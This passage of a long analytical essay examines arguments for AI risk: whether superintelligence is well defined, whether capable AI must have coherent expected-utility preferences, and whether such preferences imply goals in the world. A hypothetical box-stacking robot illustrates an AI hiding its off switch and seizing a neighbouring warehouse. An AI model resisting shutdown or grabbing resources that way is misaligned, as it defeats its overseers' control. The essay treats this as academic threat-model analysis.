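Pinker also complains that nobody has described a mechanism, meaning the parts of a superintelligence and how they would produce its abilities. Without one, a forecaster who extends a trend doesn't know what is driving it or when it might stop, and ought to be less confident. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* that people made fire long before they understood combustion, and that a forest fire burns people whether or not they understand its chemistry. They use "intelligence" as a label for an observed phenomenon. In thirty years humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees have won none, and something about human brains must help to explain the difference.

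The comparison with fire works well for intelligence and less well for superintelligence. People had seen fires before they had a theory of them, but nobody has seen a superintelligence. The chimpanzee example shows that brains can differ enormously in what they make possible, but not how much further the differences can go.

### Outperforming people without a common scale

Kelly (2017) argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence is not a single dimension. He asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla, but nobody has a scientific way to do it. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could, but it is very bad at most things that people do easily. Kelly thinks AI will likewise be different from people rather than smarter than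 them.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions but argues that comparisons of intelligence can still be meaningful. Its example is playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, hitting and other skills. The post's author is sure that every major-league centre fielder is better at the job than he is. They easily beat him at every one of those skills, so the comparison doesn't depend on how much each skill counts.

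Systems A and B from the previous section can't be ranked without choosing weights. A scored 90 in mathematics, 40 in reading people's emotions and 60 in planning, while B scored 60, 70 and 65. A system C that scored 95, 80 and 85 would beat both in all three areas, so it would rank above them whatever the weights.

| Weights (mathematics, emotions, planning) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 63.3 | 65 | 86.7 |
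| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 74 | 63 | 90 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 47 | 68.5 | 82 |

C wins every time, and it would win with any other positive weights. If the weights are m, e and p, C leads A by 5m + 40e + 25p and B by 35m + 10e + 20p, which are both always positive. C would also win if an examiner stretched or squeezed the marks in any subject, because it would stay ahead in every subject as long as better work still earned a higher mark.

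This refutes Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. A system that beat people at everything would be smarter than them in any reasonable sense, whether or not anyone ever builds one.

Kelly argues that nobody will build a single machine that outperforms people at everything. Engineers can't make one design best at everything, and a device that does many jobs usually does each of them worse than a specialised tool. After two centuries of industry, machines as a class beat people at every physical feat, but no single machine beats an average person at everything he or she does. This trade-off is real, but a system doesn't have to beat every specialised machine to outperform people. It could lose to Stockfish at chess and still beat every human player, or it could run Stockfish whenever it had to play. If there is a better-than-human program for each kind of thinking, a system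 that can reliably pick the right one and combine the results will do well at all of them, though picking and combining may be the hard part.

### Who lists the domains?

A reader of the Princeton post commented that people know which skills a centre fielder needs but have no comparable list for intelligence. The lack of such a list is a weakness in the reply, because C beats A and B in three subjects, but another examiner might add a fourth.

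A longer list of domains makes complete superiority harder. Suppose a machine has a 99 per cent chance of beating people in each domain, and the domains are independent. It has about a 90 per cent chance of beating them in all of ten domains, 37 per cent for a hundred, and about 1 in 23,000 for a thousand. Someone who wants to deny that a machine is superintelligent can therefore keep dividing domains until people come out ahead in one. People may also leave abilities they take for granted out of the list. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) highlights metacognition, the monitoring of one's own work that lets a person notice a mistake and recover before it leads to others.

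Bostrom's definition avoids part of the difficulty because it requires superiority only in "virtually all" domains. A few remaining human advantages would not necessarily change much. Suppose the fourth subject is judging wine, where A scores 50 and C scores 20. C no longer beats A at everything, but if the other three subjects share the remaining weight equally, A overtakes C only when wine counts for more than 44 per cent, a weighting very few people would choose.

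But averages can be misleading when a job needs several abilities at once. If C were bad at noticing its own mistakes, its skill at mathematics and planning might be wasted on any long project, because an early error would spoil everything after it. A remaining human advantage matters if the machine needs that ability and can't get it from somebody else.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a looser kind of superiority. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, another page of their book's online supplement, they answer that it is not. They accept that intelligence is complicated and that progress may run into bottlenecks, but they point out that humans still vastly outclass chimpanzees. Similarly, Kelly's squirrel has a better memory for acorns than any forester, but the forester can still cut down the tree.

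Humans outclass chimpanzees partly because they live in large societies and inherit the discoveries of earlier generations. A person raised alone in a forest would be much less capable. The gap between the species therefore overstates the gap between one human brain and one chimpanzee brain. This may not be reassuring about AI, since developers can copy a model and run many instances together.

### Three senses of "intelligence" in Bostrom's book

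Another criticism is that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* shifts between three senses of "intelligence": the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do, a quantity that varies along one dimension, and skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. An argument fails if each of its steps is plausible only in a different sense of the word, even if every step looks reasonable on its own.

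The intelligence explosion is one example. Good's point that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could also design better machines uses the first sense. The conclusion that the machine's intelligence then grows exponentially seems to need the second. If a system improves at a speed proportional to its level of intelligence I, then

dI/dt = k × I,

where k is a constant, and I grows exponentially. A long list of separate abilities doesn't supply a number to use for I.

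But an explosion doesn't strictly need a single quantity. Suppose that an AI has two abilities, writing software (s) and designing chips (c), and that each speeds up progress in the other:

ds/dt = k × c and dc/dt = k × s.

If they start at the same level, both grow exactly as fast as *I* did. The explosion requires abilities that strengthen one another and that include everything essential to progress. If progress also depends on factories that take four years to build, growth will eventually be limited by how fast factories can be built. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and calling all the abilities "intelligence" doesn't help answer it.

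The other example is the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. This is easy to believe if intelligence means only skill at finding means to ends. In the broad sense, intelligence also includes pondering moral dilemmas and examining one's own aims, and the critic finds it very unlikely that a machine good at these things would keep making paperclips as its only goal. The obvious reply is that some very learned and reflective people have had terrible aims, and that a mind can understand an objection to its goal without being moved by it.

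So the charge of ambiguity is fair, but a defender can repair the argument by using the broad sense throughout. But the defender then has to argue separately for an intelligence explosion and for the orthogonality thesis.

### Attempts at a testable definition

Several groups of researchers have tried to replace the loose definitions with ones people could apply. Most of them define artificial general intelligence (AGI), and a few also define superintelligence. AGI usually means AI with roughly the range and skill of a person.

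*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, classifies systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. Sohl-Dickstein also proposed the hot mess theory. As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the levels, a "competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th. At level 5, "superhuman", the system outperforms everyone. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a version of the scheme that places Stockfish at level 5 among narrow systems. A general system at level 5 would be an artificial superintelligence, which this version lists as "not yet achieved".

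These thresholds apply the Princeton post's idea by comparing a system with people task by task. They don't solve the problem with that idea, because someone still has to choose the tasks. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scheme allows only two degrees of breadth, narrow and general. They propose five degrees instead.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does specify the tasks. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its tests follow the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on a century of factor analysis. They cover ten domains, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10 per cent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. Both scored zero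 for storing new long-term memories. As of August 2026, the project's website gave no score for any later model.

Fixing the domains in advance prevents a developer from passing by choosing favourable tests afterwards, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes. The equal weights are harder to defend. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system that can't retain anything new should count as generally intelligent, however well it scores elsewhere. If memory storage counted for 30 per cent and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to 44, and it would be zero if the ten scores were multiplied instead of added.

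Still, one ranking in the published scores doesn't depend on the weights. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten domains and better in seven, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. The dominance reply relies on comparisons of this kind, and this one is between two real systems.

This definition stops at the human level, since a system can't score more than 100 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues also say they mean an individual's abilities, not the combined skills of all well-educated people. They are therefore not trying to define superintelligence.

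In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties. Instead of computing a total score, they propose to plot a system's position in each faculty against a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. This answers part of the objection in *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) that "human-level" has no fixed meaning because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools. A system might beat the median person in all ten faculties, or reach the 99th percentile in each. Burnell and colleagues also mention the stronger test of matching the best score in the sample on every faculty.

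Most people would fail even the easiest of these standards, which is to score above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, one in eleven would. A machine that fails the test may therefore be more capable than many people who are considered generally intelligent. Researchers also can't yet apply the test properly. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and the profiles they have published describe imaginary systems.

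The most specific proposed definition of superintelligence itself comes from Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which requires a system to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. In its example, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and the AI does better in perhaps a tenth of the time. If there were 20,000 experts, they would do 200,000 years of work in total, compared with one year for the AI. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because people with better tools can do more. Without some such limit, they could match any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer.

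Nobody will ever run this comparison in full, but it describes a clear case, and a definition can be meaningful without being a practical test. Genewein and colleagues also say that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, which removes the mystical element that Pinker objected to. Their use of Legg and Hutter's score to support the idea of a continuum from human-level AI upwards is less convincing, because those scores depend on an arbitrary choice of reference machine. Hutter, who is one of Genewein's co-authors, had himself helped to show this. The comparison with experts doesn't need the score.

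Together these proposals deal with most of the vagueness, and profiles handle many dimensions better than totals do. But the proposals do little to answer Pinker's revised objection. He had already granted that anyone can define "superintelligence", and Burnell and colleagues deliberately describe what a system can do but not how. To find out whether a machine could meet these definitions, one has to look at what developers can build.

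## Would inconsistent preferences cost a capable AI anything?

Premise 2 of the risk argument is that an AI far more capable than people would have coherent preferences. Its defenders usually argue that an agent with inconsistent preferences can end up paying for something it could have kept for free, and that a very capable agent would presumably notice and stop. They support this argument with several theorems, the best known of which dates from the 1940s.

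### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern studied agents that choose between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as an 80 per cent chance of reaching a wedding on time and a 20 per cent chance of missing it. X ≿ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y means that it prefers X. A lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise is written pX + (1 − p)Z. The theorem uses four axioms:

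- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X, or both. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z, for any Z and any p between 0 and 1. Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z. A good enough chance of the best outcome beats the middle one, and a poor enough chance does not.

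The traveller from the first section satisfies continuity, since she drives when a traffic jam is unlikely enough and otherwise takes the train.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that

X ≿ Y exactly when Σ P_X(o) · u(o) ≥ Σ P_Y(o) · u(o).

Each sum runs over all outcomes o, and P_X(o) is the probability of o in lottery X. In other words, the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

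The proof also shows how to find the numbers. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. For any outcome in between, there is a gamble between the best and the worst that the agent likes exactly as much, and the outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. For the traveller, being a little late has a utility of 0.7. Completeness ensures that she can compare being late with every such gamble, and continuity ensures that she likes one of them exactly as much. Transitivity and independence then ensure that the numbers rank more complicated lotteries correctly.

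An agent that violates even one axiom has no such utility function. But the theorem doesn't show whether the violation harms the agent, because it doesn't involve trades or losses. Philosophers use money pumps to address that question.

### Three swaps and three dollars

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off for certain. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with an academic choosing among three contracts in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher title costs only $500 each time. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up for a title.

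Suppose she holds A and the dean charges $1 a swap. She pays $1 to exchange A for C, another to exchange C for B, and a third to exchange B for A. She now has the contract she started with and is $3 poorer, and the dean can begin again. (In the book he charges $20 a time.)

This version only works on people who don't look ahead. If she knows all three offers in advance, she can see that she would accept the third, so accepting the second would lead back to A with three fees paid. She prefers to stop at C, and she hasn't lost anything by doing so, because she has paid $1 for a contract she likes better.

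*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describes a scheme that also works on agents who look ahead, and Gustafsson's book uses it. The dean announces three offers, and the academic leaves as soon as she accepts one. First she can pay $1 to keep A. If she refuses, she can exchange A for B at no charge, and if she refuses again, she can exchange A for C at no charge. She reasons backwards from the third offer, which she would accept because she prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The first offer is then a choice between A minus a dollar and B, so she pays if she prefers A to B by more than a dollar. She could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

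The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that she could look at all the offers together, decide to refuse every one, and stick to that plan. But when the third offer came, she would have to refuse to trade A for C even though she prefers C. Gustafsson considers it irrational to act against one's preference at the moment of choice. Whether or not that is right, the plan is unreliable protection because she will want to break it.

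So cyclic preferences can leave even a careful planner worse off. But avoiding cycles is a much weaker requirement than satisfying the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, because an agent can avoid every cycle and still violate completeness, independence or continuity.

### From avoiding losses to maximising utility

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied this reasoning to AI in 2007. He argued that a self-improving system will want to remove any weakness that makes it lose resources for nothing, and that a system without such weaknesses must maximise expected utility. Yudkowsky developed the argument and made it widely known. He gives the example of an inconsistent agent that pays a cent to flip a switch and then another cent to flip it back. He thinks a family of theorems points to the same conclusion, that anyone who avoids this sort of waste must act on consistent probabilities and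 utilities.

In outline, the argument is:

1. An agent whose choices fit no utility function is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than some alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none.
2. A sufficiently capable AI will not follow dominated strategies.
3. A sufficiently capable AI will therefore choose as if it were maximising expected utility.

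An AI can act "as if" it were maximizing utility without storing or calculating any utilities, as long as some utility function fits its choices. If the argument worked, people could infer something about machines that nobody has built yet, whatever their design, just from their competence.

### What the theorems assume

Thornley objects that the first step is false. He went through the theorems that writers on AI safety cite and found none that states it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and a similar one by the statistician Leonard Savage show which preferences a utility function can represent, but neither includes a claim about dominated strategies. The "Dutch book" arguments do show that a bookmaker can construct a set of bets that is sure to lose money for anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability, but they don't constrain anyone's preferences.

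The complete class theorem comes closest to what the argument needs. It deals with policies, which are rules for choosing an action after each possible observation. A policy avoids domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every possible situation at least some weight. But the theorem assumes that the agent has complete and transitive preferences, which let it rank every outcome, so it can't show that capable agents will have such preferences.

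Critics in the online debate that followed thought Thornley was being unfair. They said that every theorem has conditions, and that a plain-English summary has to leave some out. They also pointed out that others had already doubted whether an AI must have preferences of the required kind. But his main opponent accepted that no theorem proves that an agent has a utility function from the fact that it avoids dominated strategies alone. The two disagreed mostly about whether people had been making a serious mistake.

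Thornley argues that completeness is not a trivial requirement, because an agent that has to choose between X and Y, and doesn't reliably choose either, need not value them equally. There are two ways to lack a preference. Someone choosing between two pots of ten dollar bills is indifferent, and adding one more bill to either pot will make them prefer it. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg probably won't give them one. Philosophers call this second condition a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

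People seem to have many such gaps. *Choices without preferences* (2025), an article in *Psychological Review*, calls the completeness axiom "neither normatively compelling nor psychologically plausible", and explains several well-known oddities in human choice by supposing that preferences are incomplete. We therefore need an argument before assuming that a machine's preferences would be complete, although gaps in human preferences don't show that a machine would have them too.

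### The egg, the album and the missing dollar

Suppose a collector can have an egg (A), the same egg plus a dollar (A+), or an album (B). She prefers A+ to A, but has no preference between A+ and B or between A and B. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give A+ and A the same number as B, while also giving A+ a higher number than A.

She starts with A+. A dealer offers her the album for it, and since she has no preference between them, she may agree. He then offers her A, the egg without the dollar, for the album, and again she may agree. She now holds A when she could have kept A+, so she has lost $1.

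Unlike the academic, she could have refused either trade without acting against any preference. Thornley therefore suggests never choosing an option that is worse than one already turned down. The collector turned down A+ when she traded it for the album (B), so she can't then take the egg (A), which is worse than A+. She keeps the album, but she still has no preference between it and the egg. If she had owned the album without ever being offered A+, she could exchange it for the egg.

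Thornley proves that the rule will never make her act against her preferences, provided that she knows what offers are coming, looks ahead, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose she turns down X and later has to choose between Y and Z. She looked ahead, and would have kept X if both Y and Z were worse than X, so at least one of them is not worse. The rule could make her act against her preferences only by forbidding Y when she prefers Y to Z. But it forbids Y only if Y is worse than X. Z, being worse than Y, would then also be worse than X, so she would have kept X.

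The rule requires a record of past offers. An AI that starts every task with no memory of earlier ones could lose the dollar over two conversations, because in the second it wouldn't know that it had given up A+. Developers can fix this fairly easily by giving the system a log to consult.

### Gustafsson's money pump for completeness

Gustafsson agrees that the collector's two trades are a poor way to exploit anyone. She may stop at the album, and then the dealer has only swapped one collectible for another. But he thinks a longer series of offers would force her to pay.

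He first argues that she ought to be cautious. If she makes both trades, she has paid for something she could have kept, so one of the two choices must have been irrational. It can't be the second, because by then A+ is gone and she has no preference between the remaining options, so it must be the first. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what she does afterwards, so the first trade was a mistake even if she refuses the second. In general, she shouldn't give up what she has for a later choice that might leave her with something worse and can't leave her with anything she prefers.

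A cautious collector would refuse the dealer's first trade and keep her dollar. But suppose she owns the egg, and the dealer announces four offers. She leaves as soon as she accepts one, and if she refuses them all, she keeps the egg for free.

| Offer | What she leaves with if she accepts | What she would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The egg, minus $1 | Accept |
| 2 | The egg, minus $2 | Either |
| 3 | The album | Accept |
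| 4 | The album, minus $1 | Either |

We again reason backwards. At offer 4 she has no preference between keeping the egg and paying $1 for the album, so she might do either. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave her with the album minus $1, which is worse than the album she can have now, and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to the album. So she would accept offer 3. This means that at offer 2 she is in effect choosing between the egg minus $2 and the album, and she has no preference between them. Refusing offer 1 could then leave her with the egg minus $2, and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to the egg minus $1. So if she is cautious, she will accept offer 1 and pay the dollar at once.

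One objection is that she could decide to keep the egg and refuse all four offers. She would never be tempted to break this plan, because she never prefers what the dealer is offering. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls this strategy the "Conservative Approach", which means following the plan you have adopted as long as you don't prefer to depart from it. Thornley's rule is similar. Gustafsson concedes that his money pump for completeness would fail if rationality required people to stick to their plans in this way, but he sees no such requirement. By offer 4, she can no longer get the album she could have had at offer 3, and he thinks lost opportunities shouldn't affect what she does next.

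Gustafsson may be right about rationality, but the argument about AI has to show that a capable AI would have complete preferences. An AI that sticks to its plans keeps its dollar whether doing so is rationally required or merely allowed. If the habit takes little effort, never goes against the AI's preferences and prevents losses, a developer might well train it in, and a clever system might adopt it on its own. Gustafsson's argument shows that an agent with incomplete preferences can lose money if it lacks this habit, but it gives little reason to think that a superintelligence would lack it.

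Much of the case for the other axioms depends on completeness too. Gustafsson's arguments against cyclic preferences and for a weak form of independence don't require completeness, but his arguments for full transitivity, the usual form of independence, and continuity all assume that the agent can compare any two options. Gustafsson had already pointed out in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* that a money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rationality permits incomplete preferences.

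A further problem with continuity is that violating it doesn't guarantee a loss. Suppose someone prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death, however small, to get the second bar. Gustafsson shows that such a person will pay a fixed amount to remove a risk of death, however close to zero it is. Paying may be foolish, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because the risk was real. He therefore calls this only "almost" a money-pump argument.

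### Would an AI fill in its own gaps?

Several people in the online debate argued that preferential gaps would not last. One suggestion was that Thornley's rule fills them in by itself. Once the collector has given up the egg and a dollar for the album, she will always refuse to trade the album for the egg alone. Someone watching from then on might conclude that she values the album at least as much as the egg and a dollar. After enough choices of this kind, a utility function might fit everything she does.

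This is partly right, because the rule restricts her later choices more as she turns down more options. But it only applies to options worse than those she has turned down, so gaps remain wherever she has had no such choice. The function that fits her behaviour would also depend on the order in which the offers came, so nobody could have predicted it from her preferences at the start.

A better argument uses chance. Critics pointed out that an agent facing many random choices may need to settle its preferences in advance or risk following a dominated strategy. Imagine an AI that runs a museum and cares about visitor numbers and about the condition of the collection, with no fixed view on how much of one is worth how much of the other. A coin toss will decide which of two proposals it receives. On heads, it can gain 3 points for visitors and lose 1 for conservation. On tails, it can gain 3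 points for conservation and lose 1 for visitors. In both cases it has a gap between accepting and leaving things as they are. The average results of its four possible plans are:

| Plan | Visitors | Conservation |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both proposals | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only on heads | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Accept only on tails | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Accept whichever comes | +1 | +1 |

If the AI leaves things alone whenever it has no preference, it does worse on average in both respects than if it accepts whatever is proposed. Thornley's rule doesn't help when the proposal arrives, because the AI hasn't turned down anything better than what it has. To do better, the AI has to consider the whole range of possible proposals beforehand and choose a plan. Similarly, two departments that can each veto any change both gain if they agree in advance that each will give way when the other has more to gain.

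Each of the three sensible plans also corresponds to a fixed rate of exchange. An AI would accept only on heads if it gave visitors more than three-quarters of the total weight, only on tails if it gave them less than a quarter, and in both cases if it gave them a share in between. So an AI that avoids the bad plan chooses as if it had complete preferences, at least about these proposals.

This is probably the best case for expecting capable agents to become more coherent, because an agent gains here by doing the kind of planning that capable agents are good at. But an AI that refuses both proposals gives up a gain only on average, and it may never notice, since it has no reason to regret refusing once the coin has landed. The pressure toward coherence also extends only as far as the AI plans. Even when it does plan, it has no preference among the three sensible plans, so it can pick one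 arbitrarily and pick differently next year for proposals it hasn't yet considered.

Training might remove gaps as well. Developers often train a model by scoring each of its answers, and any two scores can be compared. If the album scores 6 and the egg scores 5, training makes the model more likely to choose the album, whether or not it began with a preference. But the scores used to train a system don't necessarily become its goals, as MIRI itself argues. The resulting preferences might still be complete, but someone would need to show that they are. Developers could also deliberately train gaps into a model by rewarding it for choosing unpredictably between certain options.

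### Who would run the pump?

The second step of the coherence argument is that a capable AI will avoid dominated strategies. The philosopher Adam Bales disputes this in a paper that Riley Harris has summarized. Bales accepts that there are some reasons to believe it. Developers will work hard to make AI competent, customers will abandon systems that waste their money, and AI may help to improve later AI. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, these pressures should make AI less exploitable, but he doubts that they would eliminate exploitability entirely.

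Company boards are one of his examples. Suppose Alice ranks three proposals Z, X, Y, while Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Each person's preferences are consistent. But Alice and Bob outvote Carol to choose X over Y, Bob and Carol outvote Alice to choose Y over Z, and Alice and Carol outvote Bob to choose Z over X. The board's preferences are therefore cyclic, like the academic's. Many companies still decide by majority vote despite fierce competition, presumably because outsiders can rarely exploit the cycles or because voting has other advantages.

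To exploit an AI in this way, someone has to discover a cycle or a gap in its preferences, own or control the things it wants, and make the offers in the right order before anyone intervenes. If the cycle concerns a rare mineral, only someone with a supply of the mineral can exploit it. Gustafsson's arguments don't depend on how likely this is, since he holds that rational preferences must be safe from exploitation in every possible situation. But a real AI gains nothing by changing its preferences to avoid a loss that could only happen in an imaginary market.

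Consistent preferences would also give an AI only limited protection from exploitation. Fraudsters, better-informed investors and governments that make threats can all take advantage of people whose preferences satisfy every axiom. Bales points out that effort spent making preferences consistent can't go towards other things, such as understanding financial markets. Exactly maximising expected utility also takes too much computation for any realistic system that represents the world in fine detail, so such a system could at most approximate it.

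Inconsistent preferences can also cause a less obvious problem if an AI designs its own successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To make the successor consistent, it has to remove one of these preferences, perhaps by making the successor prefer A to C. But the successor will then spend money to get A instead of C, which is a waste by the original AI's standards because it prefers C.

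AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, sets out when the risk of loss would change an agent. The agent has to be able to detect the inconsistency and care about the likely loss, the loss has to be large enough to deserve attention, and either the agent or its developers have to be able to alter its preferences. Grace concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence, but that it may often be too weak to matter.

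Bales and Grace are persuasive about deliberate exploitation, but an agent can waste resources without anybody exploiting it. AI Impacts gives the example of a company that rotates between three chief executives with different views. It might spend one week expanding into textiles and the next closing everything outside its main business. An AI that kept reversing its decisions on a long project would also lose time and materials, and its developers would probably notice, because unfinished projects are easy to see. Preference cycles that affect an AI's everyday work are therefore likely to be wasteful and to disappear, but cycles among options it seldom meets could survive indefinitely. How many cycles language models have now is an empirical question.

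Gaps in preferences, by contrast, do little harm to an agent that keeps to its plans, except in cases like the museum's. A capable AI might therefore be very consistent about money, time and computing power, which it trades every day, and have no settled view on many other things. This falls short of premise 2, because no single utility function would describe all its choices. Such an AI may still be worrying, because it could steadily pursue some outcomes without ranking them all. Bales adds that even a complete ranking would reveal little by itself, since any behaviour fits some utility function.

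## Does having consistent preferences mean pursuing goals in the world?

Premise 3 of the risk argument is that a highly capable AI's preferences would concern the world people live in. Consistent preferences don't guarantee this, because the coherence theorems don't limit what an agent's preferences can be about. Rohin Shah illustrates this with a robot that does nothing useful.

### A robot that only twitches

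In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah describes a robot that constantly twitches. Suppose that each second it can twitch its left arm, twitch its right arm or keep still, which allows 3^10 = 59,049 sequences in ten seconds. If a utility function assigns 1 to the sequence the robot actually carries out and 0 to every other sequence, the robot gets the highest possible utility.

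The same construction works for a machine that responds to its surroundings. Let h be the history so far, meaning everything the machine has observed and done, and let a be an action. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the machine would do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

The machine scores 1 at every step whatever it does, so it is a perfect maximiser. Shah's other examples are an agent that always picks the action starting with the letter A, and one that follows a randomly generated list of instructions. None of them can be money-pumped, because none would prefer to have kept anything it gave up. Yet none of them is goal-directed, in the sense of reliably acting to bring about certain states of the world and adjusting when circumstances change.

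A co-author of an earlier paper that used this construction pointed out that if the machine's total utility is the sum over all steps, it can sometimes score more by lasting longer. Say the robot's battery runs out after 100 twitches. If it spent five steps plugging itself in, it would score nothing for those steps, but it could then twitch 1,000 times. So a robot that just twitches until its battery runs out is not maximising that sum. To fix the construction, the machine has to score zero forever after its first departure from the sequence.

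A robot that maximises its number of twitches is easy to confuse with one whose motors are wired to a random number generator. Only the maximiser has a reason to guard its power supply, and it could be a threat if it were very capable. If the random robot breaks down at noon, the utility function that fits its behaviour gives 1 to a history in which it breaks down at noon.

Shah regards the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a way to describe choices briefly. Ten outcomes give 45 pairs to choose between, but if the choices are transitive, a ranked list of ten describes them all. There are infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, but if the agent satisfies the axioms, ten numbers are enough to describe its choices among them. Those numbers can be anything. He also imagines a world without chance, in which an AI can predict everything exactly. If superintelligence is dangerous in the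 real world, it is presumably dangerous there too. But the axioms about gambles are irrelevant in that world, leaving only the requirement to rank outcomes consistently, and it would be very odd if human extinction followed from that.

### Histories and states

Grace gives an everyday version of the problem. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and back ends up where she started, with less money. The airline hasn't money-pumped her, because she wanted to spend time in Paris. The academic who swapped contracts until she was $3 poorer could offer the same defence if she valued a varied career more than the post she ended up with.

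Both defences appeal to preferences over histories, which cover the whole course of events, including the agent's own actions. Preferences over states cover only how the world is at a given moment, however it got that way. If a robot stacks boxes until a worker switches it off at noon, a preference over histories can cover the stacking and the switching off, while a preference about the state at noon can cover only how things are then, such as where the boxes are.

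| What happens | Utility if only the exact history counts | Utility if the number of boxes counts |
|---|---|---|
| It stacks 20 boxes and a worker switches it off | 1 | 20 |
| It hides the switch and stacks 50 boxes | 0 | 50 |
| It takes over the warehouse next door and stacks 500 | 0 | 500 |

If the robot can only do what is in the first row, both utility functions fit its behaviour equally well. They imply different behaviour once it can also do what is in the other two rows. Under the exact-history function, hiding the switch is a mistake, because the only history with value includes being switched off at noon. Under the box-counting function, the robot has a reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire more space. The usual risk argument depends on reasons like these, which exist only if the agent can reach a better result by another route.

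But a preference over histories isn't automatically harmless. A machine that cares how many boxes are stacked over a century has such a preference, and it would have the same reasons to hide the switch. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders say they expect an AI to have a utility function over the whole course of events that still favours some results over others. Preferences over states alone would also be too narrow to describe what people want, since a fair election and a rigged one can put the same person in office. The important question is whether an AI would treat many different courses of action as good so long as they led to a certain result.

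A language model trained only to predict text is a more realistic case than the twitching robot. A reader of *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, a 2023 forum post by DragonGod, suggests that such a model may be quite coherent, since its behaviour in one context doesn't undermine its behaviour in another. But the utility function that describes it depends only on its next output, not on what anybody does with the text.

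### What the theorems take for granted

Shah argues that a twitching robot could, in principle, be intelligent. Part of it might predict the future very accurately and compute how to change it, while having no influence on the motors. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot. The case for expecting goals therefore rests on what developers are likely to build rather than on the theorems.

Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, thinks Shah has refuted a claim that Yudkowsky never made. Kosoy reads Yudkowsky as claiming only that if an agent already pursues goals, expected utility maximisation is the right mathematical model of it. In the same way, aerodynamics describes anything that flies without implying that a particular machine will fly. Kosoy accepts that the theorems don't imply that an agent has goals, and that the model predicts little until someone restricts the utility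 functions it may use. Shah replies that many readers came to believe the stronger claim, whether or not Yudkowsky intended it.

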